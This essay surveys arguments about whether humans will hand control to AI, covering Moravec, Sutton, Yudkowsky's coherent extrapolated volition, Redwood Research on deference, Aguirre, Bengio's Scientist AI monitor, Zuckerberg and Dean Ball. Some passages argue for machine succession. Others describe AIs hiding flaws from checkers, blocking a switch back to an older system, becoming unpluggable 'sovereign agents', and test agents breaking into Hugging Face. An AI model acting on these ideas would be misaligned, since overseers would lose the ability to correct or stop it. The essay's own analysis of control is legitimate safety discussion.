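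David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, drew a similar comparison in a podcast that Robert Wilbin posted. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. One of Davidson's readers objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The aristocrats are the better example, since nobody had to overthrow them. But they lost their position to other people, so their decline shows only that an old elite can miss out on new wealth, not that the wealth could end up outside human control.

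Voters are in a weaker position than owners. In the milder version of their scenario, Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections will continue but that politicians will rely on machines to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws are. Davidson replies that this would be fine if the machines were well aligned, meaning they did what people wanted. He also thinks everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues list such "AI delegates" among their remedies. A delegate could help a voter find out what a law would do to her, but it could not give her leverage over a government that no longer needed her.

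### Could honest machines warn people in time?

Davidson's best argument is that the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would have truthful, superhuman advisers who would warn them if they were about to lose control. A group that small should be able to reach an agreement, and its members would have strong reasons to do so. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

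Kulveit doubts that these leaders control their institutions even now. He expects a government's machines to serve the government as an institution, so its leaders will gradually be reduced to approving the machines' decisions. If the machines served a president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship. One of his co-authors added that some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting machines take over afterwards. If some accepted, others would have to do the same to keep up.

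Davidson then tried to make the best case he could against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. People might prefer machines that flatter them and their political side, so companies would stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths, and in time even the companies' own leaders would have nobody to warn them. Users' ratings of Claude offer a little support for the first step. But he doubts the rest, because employees would still want honest machines for their own use, and machines have to be truthful wherever people can check. He guesses that all of humanity losing its power despite well-aligned machines is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from badly aligned ones or an extreme concentration of power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the same outcome as the default. Neither writer derives his view from data.

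People also have limited time to respond. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. In *What failure looks like*, he suggested that there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. A warning from an honest machine would help, but only while people could still manage without the machines, which is also when they would find the warning easiest to ignore.

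If Davidson is right, a few humans would still steer history, but nearly everyone else would be a spectator. Those few would be full participants, provided they understood what their advisers told them.

### Did people ever have control to lose?

Nobody controls the world economy today, and most people have little influence on their own government. Christiano concedes that, for a while, the forces taking control away from people would look much like corporate lobbying. He expects reasonable people to disagree about whether the machines' goals are worse than shareholders' or corrupt officials'.

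Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that people have ever been firmly in charge, but states and economies have always needed people, even to do terrible things. Those that could not keep enough people fed and willing to work have tended to collapse. This dependence gives people a power that does not require them to understand the system or agree on a plan for it. Railway workers can stop the trains by going on strike, even if none of them could run the company, but they would lose that power if the trains drove and repaired themselves.

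## Who expects people to hand control to machines, and on what terms?

Some people who expect machines to take over think it would be a good thing. Others would accept it only if the machine first passed demanding tests or acted on what people would want if they were wiser. Others dislike the prospect but see no way to prevent it.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed machine successors in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which human culture could continue without human biology. He forecast a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in the online collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*), but he did not regard this as oblivion. He noted that people pass on their genes but much of what they have learned dies with them, and that a machine could preserve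 it.

The idea still has followers. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) relays an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He thought they could upload their consciousness instead. This is one guest's memory of one host, so it isn't evidence of how common the view is.

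Moravec's terms were milder than "usurped" suggests. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, companies run entirely by robots pay taxes, and governments pass the money on to people as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Robots can't vote, and their designers build company law into their characters so that they have no desire to cheat. Law-abiding companies join together to suppress any that break the law. People who want to become powerful machines must give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth, with a severance payment to help them settle in space.

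Human voters formally keep their authority under this plan. But Moravec also expected companies to develop detailed models of human psychology and to steer their customers with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company that can do this can also steer voters, so human control depends on the built-in laws. He admitted that robots would sometimes interpret these laws creatively and that people would need time to adjust them. Two years earlier, in *The Universal Robot*, he had predicted that robots would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own" while also becoming indispensable. If so, people might discover a mistake in the laws only when they could no longer manage without the robots.

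Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from experience, also welcomes successors, but on different terms from Moravec's. Moravec had few qualms about keeping intelligent machines in bondage, because people could build them to enjoy it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton calls for "decentralized cooperation" with machines and opposes central control based on fear.

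Sutton told Patel that designed minds would be the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In his view, humans and animals can reproduce without knowing how their intelligence works, whereas designers would understand the minds they made and so could change them at will. This is optimistic about the designers, given that Sutton complained earlier in the same interview that large language models are so complex that nobody really knows what information has gone into them.

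Sutton thinks people can choose to see such machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel objected that kinship is little reason to trust a successor with power, since the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. He added that even a Russian who was tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

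Sutton replied that people should not feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first, and that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. The second point is true, but Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that human rulers still need ordinary people, while machines might not.

He also said that change should be voluntary. This is the most attractive of his terms, but it is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, because people cannot meaningfully agree to something that will happen regardless.

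### Is handover inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel an argument with four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the whole world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either machines or humans with machine-enhanced minds will inevitably succeed ordinary people. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he made the same four points in a talk in Shanghai.

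Vinge had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 without welcoming it. He thought that the result might be human extinction, but that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that bans the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

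Sutton's first step is true, but people have sometimes held back a technology without a world government. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Biological weapons are less encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme. AI may be harder to restrain than either, because companies can make money from it long before it becomes dangerous.

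The argument also depends heavily on the idea that anything possible will happen if one waits long enough. Let *h*ₜ be the chance that handover happens in year *t*, if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it never happens is

$$P(\text{never}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t).$$

If the yearly chance of handover stays at 10 per cent, the chance that people are still in control after 50 years is about 0.5 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the yearly chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each year, perhaps because countries get better at inspecting one another's computers, the chance that handover never happens is about 81 per cent. Sutton would have to show that the yearly chance will not fall fast enough for people to stay in control, and none of his four steps shows this.

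His fourth step is also doubtful. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. People differ little in intelligence, and humans do have far more power than chimpanzees. But people are designing the machines and can try to shape their motives, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. Moravec's contented robots would be highly intelligent and have no vote. They may be impossible to build, but Sutton's argument doesn't show that.

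The best evidence against Sutton's claim of inevitability would be a machine far more capable than its overseers that stayed under their authority for decades, including when they told it to stop doing something profitable. The claim would also be weaker if several countries able to build such a machine verifiably chose not to for a long time, or if extra intelligence brought little extra power beyond a certain point. A defender could answer "not yet" to each of these, so nobody can test the claim properly until someone gives it a date.

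Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not give people a reason to be pleased about it. Death is inevitable, and doctors still try to delay it and make it less painful. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, so people still have an outcome to influence. They are less likely to try if they believe nothing can be done, and a company that is certain its rivals will go ahead has little reason to slow down.

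### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what a superintelligence should aim at if people managed to build one that reliably kept its aim. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that it act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He did not want programmers to give it a list of moral principles, because they would leave something out or get something wrong.

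Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts. In his proposal for humanity as a whole, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

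Yudkowsky expected three difficulties, and gave each a name:

- **Spread.** The machine can't predict what someone would want, perhaps because it depends on a choice they have not made.
- **Muddle.** Someone's wishes contradict one another, as when a person would want a banana only if he didn't have one.
- **Distance.** The wiser wish is hard to explain to the person as he is now, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

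He therefore wanted the machine to be more cautious about pursuing people's distant wishes than about heeding their distant objections. If it calculated an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, it should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying what there is. Strength of feeling would also count, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the machine would consult a programmer or shut down.

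One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", and he thought his plan avoided handing that destiny to "an external god". This is only partly convincing. If nearly everyone voted for a policy and the machine predicted that wiser versions of them would be horrified by it, their vote would count for something, but the prediction might outweigh it. People would then have supplied the values behind the decision, but their actual judgment would not have changed it.

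Yudkowsky knew it is dangerous for people to override someone's choice based on what they think he would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, Fred's decision should stand, because people are bad at judging what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thought the rule should be different for a machine with enormous power. If a genie told Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky thought that would be morally little different from shooting him.

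He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the machine planned and approve or reject it. He was unsure whether this would be necessary, partly because he doubted that the past should have a veto over the future. Someone from the America of 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000 out of disgust at interracial marriage, even though slavery had ended. A Last Judge would also give humanity very little authority, since one person would make a single decision.

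The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main objections to the plan: it would be extremely difficult to build, and people's values might not converge however wise they became. Yudkowsky allowed for disagreement by having the machine leave such questions open, but it might then have very little to do. He meant the plan only as a starting point. The machine could replace itself with whatever people would prefer, including nothing, and he expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their votes to match their deeper wishes. He called his essay on the plan obsolete within two days of writing it, because he had confused a method for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one.

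### Should the best judge be in charge?

Yudkowsky's machine would sometimes overrule people because it knew better. The general case for letting it do so is short:

1. Whoever would make a decision best should make it.
2. Machines will make the important decisions best.
3. So machines should make the important decisions.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing more than others doesn't give someone a right to rule them. He accepted that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know more about which these are. But his reply to the expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a neighbour may be right that someone should exercise more, but he still can't order her to go running.

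Estlund thought that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that claims to superior wisdom rarely provide one. Even if educated people vote more wisely on average, others can reasonably suspect that the educated also share an undetected bias. That worry is stronger with a machine, because its designers may be unable to say what it learned in training and its mistakes may not resemble human ones.

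However, Estlund thought competence mattered too. A government could make every decision fairly by tossing a coin, so he argued that democracy also has to make better decisions than chance would. In another of his examples, a flight attendant orders passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund thinks they must obey even if they never agreed to, because it would be wrong of them to refuse. Defenders of machine rule might use the same argument to claim authority for a machine that could end a pandemic. But the passengers can see the wreckage for themselves, and the attendant's authority over them ends after the rescue. The argument would be much weaker for a machine that was the only source of information about the emergency and kept its power afterwards.

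John Danaher, a legal scholar, applied Estlund's reasoning to computers in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He used "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms to make or shape public decisions. He argued that good results aren't enough to make such decisions legitimate, because people must also be able to take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. If a welfare office stops a woman's payments because a program gave her a high risk score, and nobody can explain the score, she can't challenge the reasoning behind it, even if the score is accurate.

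Danaher considered two remedies and doubted both. People could refuse to use the algorithms, but they would then lose the better decisions that made the algorithms attractive. They could also try to keep up by reviewing the results or working more closely with the machines, but he did not expect this to work as the systems became more complex.

Defenders of delegation can answer that people already obey decisions they do not understand. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Few borrowers could explain the economic models behind their mortgage payments, but citizens do not usually call the rates illegitimate for that reason. Judges likewise decide cases on grounds that most defendants would struggle to explain.

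This is a good answer to anyone who demands that every citizen understand every decision, but other people can follow these decisions and reverse them. When British inflation passed 11 per cent in 2022, economists outside the Bank of England could use public data to argue that it had raised rates too late. The government sets the Bank's inflation target, and by law the Treasury can take over monetary policy in extreme circumstances. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and 18 years later a constitutional amendment allowed one, which the court could not prevent.

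A superintelligence might make decisions that no human expert could follow, so the comparison with courts and central banks gets weaker as machines improve. Danaher's requirement can still be partly met if people understand the choice itself, such as whether to retire two years later for a larger pension, and can get honest answers about its consequences.

### Deferring only after evidence

The British government could let the Bank of England set interest rates because economists had long experience of central banks. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so some researchers would first rely on a less capable machine. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to defer to AIs will become less and less practical, because anyone who refuses will fall behind. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, also expects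 control to fail once systems are capable enough. One main strategy it sees is to let AI systems do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, managing other dangers and making strategic decisions.

The nonprofit thinks it safest to do this with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. A more capable system could work faster, but it would also be better at deceiving people and harder to test. Timing is difficult because a feedback loop like the one Good expected could follow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood told Patel that systems roughly matching the best human AI researchers could start one.

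To delegate decisions to a machine without handing over control, people need evidence that it is trustworthy, a limit on what it decides, and a way to take the decisions back.

Yudkowsky proposed that nobody should set such a machine irrevocably in motion until it is clearly better than its programmers at checking whether machines of its kind work properly. Someone could test this by hiding 200 flaws in a set of designs. If the programmers found 120 and the machine found 190, they would have good reason to use it as a checker. But as with the SmartVault, the test would provide little evidence about whether the machine could find flaws that people could not imagine. A machine that was secretly working against people could also find every planted flaw without reporting the real ones it wanted to leave in. Redwood therefore requires that the systems not be scheming against people, which is one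 of the hardest things to establish.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that some safety research is much easier to check than the rest. When a machine does the research, people can test by experiment whether a new training method makes models more honest. They cannot test whether a method will still work on a system far more capable than any that exists, so they have to judge the argument that it will. People could therefore start by giving machines only the research whose results can be tested.

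That would be a sensible limit, but Redwood's full version of deference has almost no limit, because it includes strategic decisions. Narrower limits are also hard to keep, because waiting for people takes time and costs money, as it did for the bank that reviewed its loans.

People who hand control to machines may lose the ability to take it back, even if nobody intends that. If a profession with 40-year careers stops training newcomers, half of its members will be gone in 20 years and all of them in 40. Written instructions are a poor substitute for their experience. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, the code name for a classified material it had produced for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the country had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers eventually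 made the material again, but only after costly delays.

People can preserve a skill if they are willing to pay for the training. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 in case satellite navigation failed. But teaching officers to use a sextant is cheap, and they can navigate reasonably well with one. Keeping thousands of people practising research that machines do better would cost far more, and those people might still be unable to take over once the machines' work had advanced beyond their understanding.

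People can sometimes take a job away from someone without being able to do it themselves. A patient who can't operate on herself can still change surgeons. Similarly, people could keep a thoroughly tested older AI system and return to it if they lost confidence in a newer one. They would have to keep hospitals and power grids able to run on the older system, and practise switching back regularly. This could let people take control away from a newer system long after human skills had faded.

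Switching back to the older system would not help if it had the same hidden fault, or if the newer one could prevent the switch. Machines might also have trouble trusting their successors. Sutton told Patel that an AI which absorbed what a copy of itself had learned could take in "hidden goals" along with the knowledge. If Redwood is right that control eventually becomes infeasible, people will be able to take decisions back only if the machine lets them. Yudkowsky accepted this, which is why he wanted the machine's aims to include stopping if people would want it to.

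## Who expects people to keep their influence, and how?

Many people think humans can keep their influence, including most heads of the large AI companies, at least in public. Some would leave the most powerful machines unbuilt, while others would build them and give one to everybody. By contrast, Moravec and Sutton welcomed machine successors, and Redwood Research doubts that people can refuse to defer to machines for long.

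### Leaving the most powerful machines unbuilt

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop companies from building AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans, because such systems could replace people altogether. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI. He thinks people can manage a chess program, which is highly intelligent but can only play chess; a self-driving car, which acts on its own but only drives; and a simple chatbot, which can discuss almost anything but waits for someone to ask.

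Governments would first need to know who was using how much computing power. They would then cap the amount anyone could use to train or run a system, partly through locks built into AI chips, which only a few companies make. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful. Those who built more limited systems would get some legal protection. The more dangerous a system was, the more evidence of its safety a developer would have to provide before building it.

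Aguirre does not think people could control such a machine if they built it. In *Control Inversion*, also from 2025, he argues that people control a machine only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks people could not have this control over a superintelligence, even one that shared their aims, because it would think much faster and in much more detail than they do. A machine that works fifty times faster than its owner does ten weeks of work in her eight-hour day. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the earlier essay, Aguirre asks at what point a chief executive with such a machine would only be clicking "yes, go ahead".

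A cap on computing power would get weaker as developers found ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a dangerous system needed ten times the computation the cap allowed, developers could build it legally in a little over two years. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary data centres.

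Competition is a bigger obstacle. Aguirre sees four ways the race could end: the racers could stop by agreement or under outside pressure, one could win and stop the others, they could destroy one another's ability to race, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He wants the first, but he admits that people will answer any proposal to stop by saying that a rival would rush ahead.

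His plan allows humanity to build something more powerful later, once it understands the science and has institutions fit to govern the result. This makes the plan easier to accept, but he wants "humanity as a whole" to decide whether to go ahead, and humanity has no procedure for doing so.

### Buying time

Other people want to build the machines more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to develop a framework for slowing and overseeing AI development. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*.

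In September Dario Amodei followed with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, but it cannot take the other two alone.

Slowing AI development helps if people use the extra time. Suppose outside evaluators need four months to examine a new model properly, and a company trains one every two months. After a year the company has six models and the evaluators have examined three. If the company halves its pace, the evaluators can keep up. This would address Wiener's worry that people understand what a machine has done only after it is too late. It would not help with what Vinge called a strongly superhuman mind, which the evaluators could not follow even if they had forty years.

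Companies have already slowed down when they thought a model was dangerous. Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, Sam Altman told Axios that progress on safety would set his company's pace from then on. Meta delayed its Muse model for months. But each company made its own decision and could reverse it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has warned that any policy that delays American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead. If he is right about how close the race is, voluntary pauses will tend to be short.

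Another objection, made in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, is that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want such machines at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Amodei told CBS that he would favour some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, but that setting it up would be "the work of years". A slowdown would have to last long enough for governments to set up that oversight, and some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

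### Machines that advise and do not act

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed building AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. He and his colleagues described this system, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories to explain its observations and estimate how likely each was to be true. Another part would use these theories to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer was. Bengio has compared the system to a psychologist, who can predict how a dangerous person will behave without sharing that person's aims.

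The Scientist AI would treat what people write as something to explain. If a website said that a drug cured migraines, the system would consider several possible explanations, such as that the drug works or that the writer is selling it. Training an AI system to please its users doesn't push it in the same way to separate what is true from what people say. This approach is a sensible response to the diamond-in-the-vault problem, in which a reporter might learn to tell people what they already believe. Researchers would still have to show that training produces an honest reporter.

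Bengio and colleagues would also use the Scientist AI as a guard on other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. The threshold would have to be very low. With a threshold of one in a million, a company whose machines took a million actions a day could still have nearly one disaster a day on average.

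A machine that only gives advice is easy to turn into one that acts. Someone can write a short program that requests the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. That person will be faster than a competitor who stops to think about each answer, so a plan to limit machines to giving advice needs a law or an agreement to back it up. Even without such a program, people keep their influence only if they sometimes reject the advice for reasons of their own.

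### An agent for everyone

Zuckerberg thinks the main danger is that too few people will have a superintelligence. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes that everyone have a personal agent that pursues its owner's goals rather than the company's. He argues that no single superintelligence could be kind to everyone because people want incompatible things. This is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's plan for a machine that acts on humanity's shared wishes.

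Zuckerberg thinks a balance of power would keep people in control. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He expects the same in business and computer security, with billions of agents holding one another in check.

The courtroom is a convenient example because the two sides are evenly matched and a judge decides. An attack with an engineered virus is different. If a billion people had superintelligent agents and one in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a hundred would-be murderers would have expert help. Zuckerberg replies that the police and the army would have more computing power, that governments can restrict dangerous materials, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done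 so. However, making them took considerable skill during those decades. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would handle a single disaster too large to learn from.

Zuckerberg raises a second problem himself. Suppose an AI system that improves itself learns to get *g* times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power. If it runs on a share *x* of the world's computing power, it has more effective power than everyone else combined when

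$$x > \frac{1}{1+g}.$$

Zuckerberg suggests that *g* could be 100 or more, in which case the system would need only about 1 per cent of the world's computing power. In response, he says companies should devote "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals and use the rest for self-improvement, so as to stay competitive. On his own figure of 100, this isn't nearly enough, because if people had 80 per cent of the computing power and self-improving machines had 20, the machines would be 25 times as powerful.

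His plan could still work if every improvement quickly spread to the agents that serve people, because everyone's power would then grow together. He says that rivals copy innovations within months, but also that a lead of even two months is incredibly valuable. A self-improving machine might do a great deal in that time.

Platformer points out that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's interests. He wants faster approval for data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for learning from competitors' models. He isn't a neutral judge of whether distributing Meta's products is the safest course, though he may still be right. He also gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, but he controls most of the votes that elect the board.

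### Relying on slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anything so drastic will be necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and that adoption is usually slow. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

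Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will have time to adjust, and that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but independent researchers later found that the program missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next program.

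They also question how far machines can surpass people in ways that bring power. They expected trained people with ordinary tools to remain competitive at tasks such as forecasting, where the world's uncertainty limits how well anyone can do. That prediction has held up only partly, since AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on standard questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system, if built and deployed soon, would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what machines will be able to do, and when.

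Current unemployment levels give some support to the view that adoption is slow. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that someone who had heard a description of today's AI systems five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Unemployment figures lag, though, because they reflect what companies have done with earlier systems.

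Slow adoption also protects people least at AI companies, where they may need protection most. These companies use their own products almost at once, as Anthropic has done with Claude in writing code. If machines come to do most AI research, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals still running trials, will not matter much. A cautious organisation also can't keep out machines it never chose to adopt. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

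### Dean Ball and the silent consensus

Ball made his remark about unemployment in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He accepted that machines would become vastly more intelligent than people but rejected the idea that they should take over. The text appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and in November in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

The "silent consensus" is the belief that humans will stop being the main force in the world's affairs. Ball, who used to advise the White House on AI, thinks this belief is widespread in the AI industry, though people mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. Those who hold it share a sense that the outcome is inevitable. Some think it would be good, while others hate the idea but can't imagine a realistic alternative.

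He thinks it could happen much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition gives companies a strong incentive to do without human managers who only slow them down. People might benefit greatly, but they would be like passengers in a comfortable car, with no control over where it was going. Any work they did would be a kind of game.

Ball also considers the objection that nobody controls the world today. He agrees that no "we" decides what happens, but no other species seriously competes with humans for resources, so humans collectively have primacy. They can lose that primacy even though nobody has ever been in charge.

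Ball rejects one popular defence of human primacy, that AI is a mere tool without "genuine understanding". He thinks this is a form of denial, because machines are making progress on problems that people have failed to solve for decades. People would lose their position if it depended on being the cleverest.

Ball instead bases the case for human influence on history and rights. He says humans came "up out of the mud", discovered ethics and law, and built a civilisation that belongs to them and that they have a duty to look after. People also have lives that can go well or badly, and they bear the consequences of their own choices. A citizen keeps her standing even if her neighbour has better judgment, and Ball sees no reason she should lose it because a machine does.

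The argument from history is the weaker of the two. Nobody alive today discovered ethics or founded the first cities, so people have this inheritance only by descent from those who did or by learning from them. Ball admits that machines that have read nearly the entire written record are in some sense heirs too. Sutton would add that being here first doesn't entitle anyone to control the future.

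The argument from rights is much stronger, and it resembles Estlund's reply to the expert who wants to be boss. But it protects individual citizens, while Ball wants to protect the primacy of humans as a group. If machines had the same rights as citizens, they could outvote everyone else by copying themselves, without any person losing any rights. Ball's position therefore also requires people to deny machines equal rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that giving AI systems legal personhood would be unjustified and disastrous, and they recommend "natural-person control", among other measures.

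Ball complained that the industry has no positive vision for its institutions. The fullest account of his own suggestions is in a hostile article, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. It reports that he wanted people to stop building the kinds of AI system most likely to displace them and to set clearer limits on the power of the rest. Government and industry would agree on both measures, with incentives for the companies, because he feared that a simple ban would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did with narcotics. He also considered limiting information about AI to a trusted few.

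The Harvard Salient objects that this could give a few companies, presumably including Ball's employer, a monopoly and have taxpayers reward them for behaving well. It also presents him as willing to give up some basic liberal principles. According to the Harvard Crimson's more careful report, Ball said that many of these principles "may well have to go out the window" if companies run by machines began to beat those run by people.

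His own predictions reveal a gap in his suggestions. In a memo called "On the Loose", which Axios quotes, he predicted "sovereign agents" with no human owner, whose software would not sit in any one place where somebody could unplug it. An agreement between governments and companies would not bind such agents. At most, it could prevent companies from making them, if it came early enough.

### What the company heads say

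Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made the same refusal more plainly in an essay published on 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann proof was announced. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, according to TheWrap. He expected AI to speed up nearly every field "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". He said it was lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

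In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang argues that machines should soon be able to improve themselves because AI research takes much less intellectual power than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. This conclusion is premature. Lean could check every step of the proof, but no program can determine whether a research result is interesting or an experiment was worth running. Wang himself lists know-how and experimentation among the things machines still lack.

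He also found it hard to imagine people controlling a machine a thousand times more capable than they are. This doubt fits poorly with Zuckerberg's plan to give superintelligence to billions of people. Wang called for the whole industry to leave its "default path", but the only specific change he mentioned was Zuckerberg's proposal for dividing up computing power.

Altman had told a G20 meeting in September that "people should run the future, not AI". Three days after Wang's essay, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that such statements were aimed partly at Anthropic. According to unnamed sources, some of its employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical,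 safety-critical cases", though he had also said that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided less well.

Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a post in which he distinguished between letting machines govern and letting them do particular tasks. He thought letting them govern was a terrible idea. Autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies, and he wrote that even if they were right, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He thought machines that drove cars, designed drugs and wrote software would save many lives, but he wanted limits on using AI to build the next generation of AI, and perhaps a slower rollout where many people would lose their jobs.

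The argument against rule by machines is sound, but it will be hard to keep governing separate from doing tasks. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that the industry increasingly struggles to separate the two. Automating enough tasks could amount to handing over control, as in the bank loan example.

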